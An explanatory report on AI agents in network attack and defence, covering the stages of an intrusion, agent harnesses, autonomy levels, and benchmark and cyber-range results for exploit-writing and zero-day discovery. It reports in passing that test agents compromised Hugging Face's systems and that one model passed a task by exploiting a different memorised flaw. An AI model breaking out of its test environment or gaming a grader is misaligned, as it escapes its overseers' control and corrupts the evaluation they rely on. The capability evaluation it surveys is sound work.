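# AI Models in Cyber Attack and Defence: What They Can Exploit and Whether It Can Be Detected

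## What does it mean for an AI system to attack or defend a network on its own?

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually to steal data, spy, extort money or cause damage. Attackers have long used programs to look for weak machines, and defenders have used them to watch for intruders. But an intrusion involves many decisions, and people made most of them. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now make some of those decisions too, and arguments about "autonomous" AI attacks and defences are largely about which ones.

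### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants to copy the designs of a 400-person company that makes hearing aids, and then demand a ransom. Security teams would probably describe the attack in terms from the *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a public catalogue in which MITRE, an American non-profit, sorts attackers' methods under 14 goals.

The attacker starts outside the network, with *reconnaissance* (learning which of the company's computers can be reached from the internet) and *resource development* (renting servers, gathering tools). The company can record very little of this. Its firewall, which filters traffic between its network and the internet, logs some probing, but strangers probe it constantly, so the attacker's probes are hard to pick out.

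The attacker gains *initial access* through the server that staff use to work from home. The server's software has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and the attacker has an exploit, working code that uses the flaw. A stolen password might have worked just as well. The server's log may now contain a record of a malformed request, a crash or a login from an unfamiliar place.

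It matters whether that flaw was a "zero-day", but people use the term loosely. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers any attack on a previously unknown flaw, without specifying who did not know about it. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists competing senses, including a flaw that becomes public before the software's maker knows about it and a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. The strict sense, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, is the useful one for judging an AI model, because the model has no fix to study and no published description to copy. Many intrusions don't require a zero-day, since a flaw that was fixed two months ago can still be exploited on a server that nobody has updated.

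Once inside, the attacker runs a program (*execution*), arranges for it to run again after a restart (*persistence*) and has it contact an outside machine for instructions (*command and control*). Each step leaves a trace that a defender could record: a program that has never run on this server before, a new account or scheduled job, and regular connections to an address that no other computer in the company contacts.

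The server holds no designs, so the attacker needs to gain an administrator's rights (*privilege escalation*), steal passwords (*credential access*) and map the network (*discovery*). A defender could record an unusual program reading the place where the operating system keeps passwords, or a server that normally exchanges data with three machines suddenly contacting three hundred. The attacker then uses an administrator's real password to log in to the file server. Going from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called *lateral movement*. The record of this login is harder to judge because the login is valid, and the only suspicious sign is that the administrator's account was used from the compromised server at two in the morning.

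The attacker gathers the designs from the file server (*collection*) and sends them out of the network (*exfiltration*). These steps show up as heavy file reads and a rise in outbound traffic. The last step is *impact*, when the attacker encrypts the company's files, which is obvious even without checking logs.

Attackers do not pursue these goals in a strict order. An intruder may try to stay hidden throughout an attack, a goal called *defense evasion*. MITRE lists 47 techniques under it, more than under any other goal. Evasion can itself leave evidence, such as a machine that abruptly stops sending its logs. Attackers also have to repeat discovery on each new machine. CyberArk, a security company, describes discovery as an attempt to "figure out your environment".

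Defenders have taken some comfort from the length of this list. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, described an intrusion as a "kill chain" in which the attacker has to complete every step, while the defender needs to stop only one. The argument holds only if somebody notices a step in time to stop it.

### What the defender has to work with

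Telemetry is the record that machines and networks keep of what happens on them. Much of it comes from endpoint detection software, a program on each laptop and server that logs which programs start, which files change and which connections open. The software can usually also block a program or cut the machine off from the network. Firewalls, login systems and cloud services also keep logs. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects all this telemetry in one place, so that an analyst can connect an odd request on one server with an odd login on another.

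Lockheed Martin (2015) put its own volume at 1.75 billion sensor events a day, or about 20,000 a second. That is too many for people to read, so software screens them first and raises an alert when events match a known pattern or depart far enough from normal. At that volume, even a rule that misfired on only one event in a million would produce 1,750 false alerts a day.

People then triage the alerts, deciding which need attention. Large organisations have a security operations centre for this, a team that often works in shifts, while a small company may pay an outside firm. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes the defender's routine as detection, triage, remediation and response, and treats threat hunting (searching for intruders without waiting for an alert), forensics and root-cause analysis as separate jobs. A defensive model can be used for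 any of these tasks.

At the hearing-aid company, the login at two in the morning might well raise an alert. If the alert goes into a low-priority queue and an analyst opens it at nine, the monitoring has worked, but the designs have already been stolen. People tend to conflate three separate questions: whether a trace exists, whether software flags it, and whether anyone acts on it in time.

### From a model to an agent

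A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it can explain what a port scan is but cannot run one. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the harness as the software that provides the control loop, runs the tools and manages the turns, so that the model can keep acting without a person stepping in. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps.

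In each pass through the loop, the model produces a command, the harness runs it on a real machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. Shahriar and colleagues divide this loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval of stored information, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of these stages, and an agent may repeat the middle ones hundreds of times within a single plan.

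The harness also has to condense the record of the attack periodically, because an attack on a network produces far more text than a model can hold at once. If the condensed version leaves out a password the agent needs later, the agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with hacking skill. This is one reason the same model can do well in one team's test and badly in another's. Shahriar and colleagues, who reviewed 274 papers, attribute the offensive power of many systems to the harness rather than the model, partly because the model alone often refuses the same task when someone asks it directly.

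### Automated attacks before language models

Attacks that run without human control are much older than AI agents. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. According to Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the worm collected information about users and neighbouring computers, used it to break into those computers through flaws in their software, and left a copy that tried to spread "in the same manner". It reached an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 percent of the internet at the time.

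The Morris worm responded to its surroundings in a limited sense, because it took its list of targets from whatever machine it was on, but its methods never changed. It could infect only two families of computer and could not correct its own mistakes. The worst was that it repeatedly reinfected the same machines, which also led to its detection. According to *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack*, a history from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, a computer scientist there noticed the load on his machine jump a thousandfold within seconds, and then found oddly named files and processes. Morris realised that the worm was spreading faster than he had intended, and he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping it. The clogged network delayed the message until it was too late.

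The WannaCry worm of May 2017 was far more harmful but no more flexible. It encrypted files, demanded payment and disrupted hospitals across Britain, and it spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Each copy first tried to reach a particular web address and shut down if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address, and copies that could reach it stopped spreading. The people behind the worm could have written a new version without this check, but existing copies could not remove it themselves.

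A more sophisticated kind of automation came between the two. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. For eleven hours, machines found flaws in software, proved them with working exploits and repaired their own copies, with no human help. Jamf's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* lists the techniques they used, including fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input until it fails, and symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a given part of the code. The machines worked out new exploits during the contest, so they were not just following a script. But they worked in a simplified environment, on programs written for the contest, with standard rules for what counted as a success. They could not have read a memo in a shared folder and concluded from it that the backup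 server was the one worth attacking.

An agent can do that, at least in principle. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) makes the same distinction between earlier security automation, which ran predefined workflows that people had to update by hand, and agents, which revise their actions as results come in. Nobody has to foresee the memo, but an agent can also misread it, or spend hours and a fair amount of money on a dead end that a worm would never have entered.

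### Three degrees of autonomy

"On its own" can mean several things, and three degrees cover most of the cases.

| Degree | In an attack | In defence | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The model explains a flaw or drafts code | The model summarises an alert | Chooses and carries out each step |
| Supervised | The model scans, tries exploits and moves between machines | The model investigates and proposes cutting off a server | Approves or refuses the main decisions |
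| Goal-only | The model gets an aim, such as obtaining the designs, and does the rest | The model gets a standing order to keep intruders out, and isolates machines itself | Sets the goal and perhaps watches |

Other scales divide the same range into more levels. Shahriar and colleagues use four, and the lowest two, recommendations only and a copilot for a human operator, both count as advisory here. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) borrows six from the standard for self-driving cars and reserves the top one for a system that handles every security task in all conditions, which demands far more than goal-only operation.

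Autonomy is also separate from skill. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision, and Shahriar and colleagues point out that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action. An agent given only a goal can still perform badly. Company thresholds tend to combine autonomy and skill. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" cyber level, and one is to devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". This criterion covers both the model's autonomy and the difficulty of the attack.

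The boundary between supervised and goal-only work is blurry, because someone who approves two hundred requests in an hour is hardly deciding anything. Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents tend to be more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for human approval. Defenders have good reason to be cautious, since an agent that wrongly isolates a server causes the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. An attacker may not care about breaking something in a stranger's network.

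### How researchers test for these abilities

Researchers cannot test a model on a real company, so they build substitutes, which vary widely in how much of an intrusion they include.

The smallest test is the single-flaw task. The model gets one piece of software and one job, such as finding its vulnerability or writing an exploit for a flaw the testers already know about. Grading is nearly mechanical because the exploit either works or doesn't. These tasks isolate one skill, and they can use real software, so a success may mean a real discovery. They leave out nearly everything that happened at the hearing-aid company after the first server was compromised. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, a firm that builds tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, calls task-based tests very useful but insufficient to capture real attacks, which often take more than one task.

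Capture-the-flag tasks come from a competitive hobby. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the testing programme of the British government's AI institute, Ghanem (2025) explained that the player connects to a vulnerable server and has to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A computer can grade the answer by matching text, and past competitions supply human results for comparison. Ghanem also described several drawbacks. Players publish their solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training. Pass-or-fail grading doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. Most tasks use only Linux and a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false trails, and hardly any include realistic monitoring. A high score is therefore good evidence of technical skill but rather weak evidence that a model could find its way around a messy office network.

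A cyber range is a simulated network on which attacks can run safely from beginning to end. "The Last Ones", a range from the same institute (AISI), represents a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. The testers group these steps into nine milestones so that a partial attempt still earns a partial score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI notes that when a model stalls, it is still unclear from the score alone whether the model lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

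Ranges are also easier to attack than real networks. AISI's ranges begin at the point of initial access, and the designers of "The Last Ones" planted a route through it, so a way through certainly exists. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route.

The larger omission is an active defender. In early 2025 Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid getting caught was probably the first thing he would want to check, and he described plans for ranges with realistic monitoring. In mid-2026 AISI still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts among the things its ranges lacked, so an agent could succeed in them without avoiding detection. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) works around this by running each scenario twice on the same network, first undefended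 and then with an AI defender, and comparing how far the attacker gets. The comparison measures the effect of that particular defender only.

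## Can frontier models find and exploit software flaws without human help?

Finding and exploiting software flaws involves three abilities, which models acquired at different times. One is finding a vulnerability. Another is writing an exploit for a flaw that somebody has already described, usually to run any program on the machine. The hardest combines the two. The model is given a goal and a hardened product, meaning one with several layers of protection, and has to find the flaws and get past the protections itself.

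A model can find a flaw without being able to exploit it. In tests, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected companies and open-source developers in April 2026, found a serious flaw in software that keeps virtual machines apart on a shared computer, but could not produce a working exploit (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). In *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan treats triggering a flaw, running unauthorised code through it and reaching an attacker's goal as separate levels.

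### From published flaws to live contests

In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent built on GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 87 percent of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited only 7 percent, so it could rarely work out a flaw for itself. Other collections proved harder. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports a best result of 13 percent on CVE-Bench, a later set of published flaws in web applications.

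The evidence improved the next year because researchers began to test models on problems with no published answer. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live capture-the-flag contests. In the strongest of them, it came 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one task. The organisers had written the tasks for the event, so GPT-5 could not have seen the solutions. It did have some help, because the researchers pasted tasks into ChatGPT and sometimes showed it the error message when an answer failed. Reworr and colleagues also note that automated systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 18 zero-days in widely used open-source software and fixed 11 of them without human help.

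Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a similar improvement on private tasks. Models improved steadily on easy and medium tasks over 18 months, and the most notable change was on hard ones.

In early 2026, models still lagged at writing exploits for well-defended software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and succeeded twice. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, a model one generation newer, and got 181 working exploits. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in its next release, so the experiment tested whether the models could exploit known flaws.

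### What the main tests ask for

Four large tests supply most of the current scores, and each gives the model a different starting point. CyberGym gives it a description of a known flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives it an input that already triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley give it the software maker's published fix. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives it a real product and a goal, with no indication of where to look.

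| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of one of 1,507 known flaws in 188 projects | An input that crashes the program through that flaw | Share of flaws reproduced |
| ExploitGym | Source code, the running program, a description and a triggering input for one of 898 known flaws | Running code that the target should not allow, through the intended flaw | Pass or fail: software checks a hidden string, then a judging model reads the record of the attempt |
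| ExploitBench | Source code, the published fix and debugging tools for one of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Up to 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running any code | Software checks each capability, with partial credit |
| FrontierCyber | A real phone, database, service or other product, with a fixed starting position and goal | Reaching the goal, which reveals a hidden string | Pass or fail within bands of predicted difficulty; experts review partial progress |

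CyberGym no longer separates the leading models well. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports June 2026 scores of 85.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8 for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored about 26 percent on ExploitGym, which takes many of its flaws from the CyberGym collection and gives models the crash at the start. Most of the difficulty is evidently in turning a crash into an exploit.

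Wang and colleagues ran their main comparison with a two-hour limit per task and standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. When the researchers switched the protections on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's count fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. Old defences, such as loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory, therefore still stop most of these exploits.

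The two-hour limit probably led to an underestimate of what the best model could do. In longer runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, whereas Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past two hours. The hardest tasks involved the kernel, the core of an operating system. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of these and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one.

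By September, OpenAI had reported ExploitGym scores of 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. These scores are not comparable with the May results because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and removed the time limit. The revised version also keeps the test machines offline. Agents working on ExploitGym had earlier compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

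### Memory or skill?

ExploitBench has the most striking score and raises the most doubt about what a score means. The flaws it tests are hard to exploit, and Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw, even one that is already public. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley found that eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and could often crash the program. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran code of its own choosing, and it did so on a single flaw and only inside OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Four months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent.

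OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how those percentages are calculated. Each model gets five attempts at each of 41 flaws. It scores 100 percent on a flaw if any attempt ends with it running arbitrary code; otherwise, its score is the number of distinct capabilities it showed, divided by 16. The final score is the average across all flaws. Astra's 100 percent therefore means that it ran arbitrary code in all 41 tasks. Sol's 78.5 percent does not show how many exploits it completed, because a model that showed 12 capabilities on every flaw would score 75 percent without completing any.

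But Astra's training data may have included these flaws, which OpenAI thinks could have inflated the result. In one task OpenAI describes, Astra received a flaw and its fix but failed to exploit that flaw. It then recalled a different published flaw and used that one instead, and the attempt still counted.

OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0 percent and Sol 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of steps. Memorisation can't easily explain Astra's score. The fall from 100 to 39 percent doesn't show how much Astra had memorised, because the newer test is also harder. The test requires exploits against official Chrome releases as well as the engine alone, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution under the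 test's conditions.

Memorisation explains even less well how Astra discovered two zero-days while working on these recent flaws and used them in its exploits. OpenAI began reporting both to the maintainers. Astra was also tested on SRE-Bench, which measures whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. The 262 test files come from 19 privately written programs that had no public write-ups to memorise. Astra solved 99.2 percent within four attempts, against 68.7 percent for Sol, though understanding a program is only one part of attacking it.

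### Real products with no planted flaw

Tests built on known flaws are also biased because somebody has already shown there is something to find. ExploitGym has less of this bias than one might expect, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task and say that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Counting the longer runs, the models together solved 239 of the 898 tasks.

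FrontierCyber goes further by testing models on current phones, databases and services with their usual defences. Irregular gives the model a goal, such as reading a protected file, without knowing beforehand whether it can be achieved. It therefore has to predict the difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. Some tasks instead use an older version of a product with a known flaw, and Irregular labels these separately. Because products change as their makers fix them, Irregular compares models only on the same version of the test at the same time.

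Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the comparison with Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Irregular's predicted difficulty bands evidently do not rank the challenges very well for these models, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The overall rise from 34 to 86 does not depend on the bands.

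Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely deployed database system, a modern phone and the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines the code in a web page, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to take over an ordinary installation. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This and the seven unsolved Elite challenges show limits to what Astra could do in this test, though most organisations run plenty of software that is not fully hardened.

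### Zero-days found by Claude Mythos Preview

The largest set of claimed zero-days comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet access, then asked Mythos Preview in one paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model found almost all of the flaws they report without further human input. A second copy of the model then checked each report and discarded trivial ones.

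AI searches reported in April 2026 found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers have tested very heavily, for 16. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

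Anthropic's models had also become better at exploiting flaws. The company regularly runs its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten separate, fully patched targets. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this, and attribute its ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They also say that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

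### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Astra's results led OpenAI to rate it "Critical", the highest cyber category in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including Sol, one level lower, at "High". On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

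A model qualifies by meeting either of two conditions. The one about exploits has several parts:

- The model must both "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits", so exploiting a flaw from its published fix is not enough.
- The exploits must cover all severity levels, which includes the most damaging.
- They must work in many hardened, real-world critical systems. One lucky success would not do, and neither would a program written for a test.
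- The model must do this without human intervention.

The condition about attacks requires a model to carry out a novel end-to-end attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A model could in principle do this without a zero-day, by using stolen passwords.

The most direct evidence comes from two long experiments on widely used products. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. In one experiment, it took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12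 hours. In the other experiment, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine.

These experiments closely match the exploit condition's requirements for zero-days, hardened targets and no human guidance. Outsiders will find the requirement for "many" systems hardest to assess, because OpenAI gives details of only two such experiments and withholds the product names. OpenAI also reports that in a test called Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI does not rely on that software as its main protection, so the software is a weaker example of a hardened critical system.

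Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets. This may not contradict OpenAI's finding, because the targets differed and OpenAI gave Astra a large team of agents and up to 41 hours. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the wording of the exploit condition, but OpenAI says much less about the attack condition. Tests on cyber ranges provide more direct evidence about the attack condition.

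### Who checks the results

Developers ran many of these tests on their own models, which is an obvious conflict of interest, even though a "Critical" rating also hurt OpenAI by delaying parts of Astra's development and release. The conflict matters more for some tests than for others.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, but this matters rather little. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Software grades the attempts, and Lee and Brumley have published the code.

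ExploitGym leaves more room for error because a judging model decides whether an exploit used the intended flaw. For most models, two judges from rival companies scored each success, and people settled any disagreement. For the runs that Anthropic carried out, a Claude model was the only judge. When researchers compared the judges with human experts on 58 cases, OpenAI's judge agreed with the experts every time, while the Claude judge wrongly credited two exploits that had used a different flaw. Mythos Preview's count of 157 may therefore be a few too high, but an error of that size would not close the gap with Opus 4.6's 15.

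Irregular's results have the advantage of coming from outside OpenAI, although Irregular also works with the companies whose models it tests. Outside confirmation of the zero-days themselves is stronger evidence. In April, professional contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. A larger review was less favourable. By late May, six outside research firms, and Anthropic in a small number of cases, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were high or critical. More than a quarter of the flaws were therefore real but less severe than the model had rated them.

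Maintainers have confirmed far fewer flaws, mainly because the reports reach them slowly. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 flaws fixed by maintainers, according to a message on a mailing list hosted by the open-source security project Openwall (2026). Five months into the effort, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and calculated that only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic says the wait for human review is the main bottleneck.

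In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2026) called the low number of fixes "weird" and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. He has a fair case there, because Carlini and colleagues published comparisons only among Anthropic's own models, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure exploiting flaws rather than finding them. The secrecy is hard to avoid while the flaws remain open to attack. To partly address this, Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let outsiders verify later that it had them in April.

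The 202 fixes are probably the best answer to the criticism that developers grade their own models, because maintainers have little reason to change their code for a flaw that doesn't exist. They are still a small fraction of the 23,019 flaws that Mythos Preview estimated it had found by May. Astra's zero-days have less public confirmation. OpenAI and Irregular say they are reporting them to the affected vendors, but outsiders cannot check the browser and operating-system exploits until OpenAI names the products.

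## Can they carry an attack through a whole network?

A working exploit gets an attacker into one machine. At the hearing-aid company, the designs were on a different server, so the attacker still had to map the network, steal an administrator's password and get the files out. A model that can do each of these tasks separately may still fail to do them in sequence, because it must also keep track of what it has found, detect when an approach has failed and find another.

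Mythos Preview did better on individual tasks than on a whole network when the British government's AI Security Institute tested it in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On a simulated company network, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

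### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

That network was "The Last Ones". Stealing data from its protected database takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, averaging 22 steps over ten attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the original set-up for this range, in which the agent alternated between reasoning about its situation and issuing a command. The agent had Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common security-testing tools, and some additional cyber tools. The steps included stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out what a compiled program did.

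The average of 22 steps includes the three complete runs. Ten runs at that average make 220 steps, and the complete runs account for 96 of them, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. A typical failed run therefore got more than halfway through the attack. A real intruder who got that far could already have done damage without reaching the database.

AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network.

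AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts per version are too few to measure an improvement precisely. The two versions of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones nine times in twenty attempts, and if they were equally capable, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes about 18 percent of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that a model's cyber ability can change noticeably between releases, even when the product name stays the same.

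### Reliability over 32 steps

A long attack requires very high reliability at each step. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then the chance of completing one step raised to the 32nd power. A model that finishes the attack 30 percent of the time, like the April version of Mythos Preview, would have to succeed at each step 96.3 percent of the time. To finish 60 percent of the time, like the newer version, it would need 98.4 percent per step.

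Raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points is therefore enough to double the success rate of the whole attack. But to do that, the model has to cut its failure rate per step by more than half, from 3.7 to 1.6 percent.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model succeeds at each one 96.3 percent of the time. Under those assumptions, failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average, but Mythos Preview's lasted about 18. The later steps were probably harder, so the model tended to get through the early part of the attack and then stall.

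Retries matter even more, because a failed command rarely ends the attack on an undefended range. The agent can read the error and try something else. The table shows the effect of retrying for a model that succeeds on only 80 percent of its attempts.

| Success on each try | Tries allowed per step | Success at each step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.3% | 1 | 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 1 | 98.4% | 60% |
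| 80% | 1 | 80% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 96% | 27% |
| 80% | 3 | 99.2% | 77% |

A model with an 80 percent chance of success on each try almost never finishes the attack if it gets one try per step, but finishes about three times in four if it gets three. A fairly unreliable agent can therefore complete a long attack if its mistakes only slow it down.

The table overstates the benefit of retries in some cases. A model that lacks the skill for a step may fail in the same way every time, and one that has misunderstood the network may base all its later steps on that mistake. Success at one step can also help the attacker with later ones, since an administrator's password may make several of them easy. On a guarded network, each retry also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

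### The effect of token budgets

Retries use up tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, usually short words or parts of longer ones. Testers limit tokens because developers charge for them and an agent could otherwise continue indefinitely. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones.

The number of steps Mythos Preview completed was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected further gains from a larger budget. AISI also found that recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens. The longer runs on ExploitGym showed a similar pattern, with Opus 4.6 gaining almost nothing after thirty minutes while Mythos Preview kept adding exploits. This may be because newer models learn more from failed attempts, whereas older ones use the extra budget repeating themselves.

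A model that fails on a cyber range after 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with 200 million, and an attacker can choose how many to use. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one complete attack. On a real network, though, each failed attempt would give the defender a chance to notice the intrusion.

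### How fast tasks are getting longer

AISI had only two ranges in the spring of 2026, too few to measure a trend. It instead used a larger set of self-contained tasks, each testing a skill such as exploiting a website or analysing a compiled program. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

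In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

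Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview appeared roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and, on every attempt, completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

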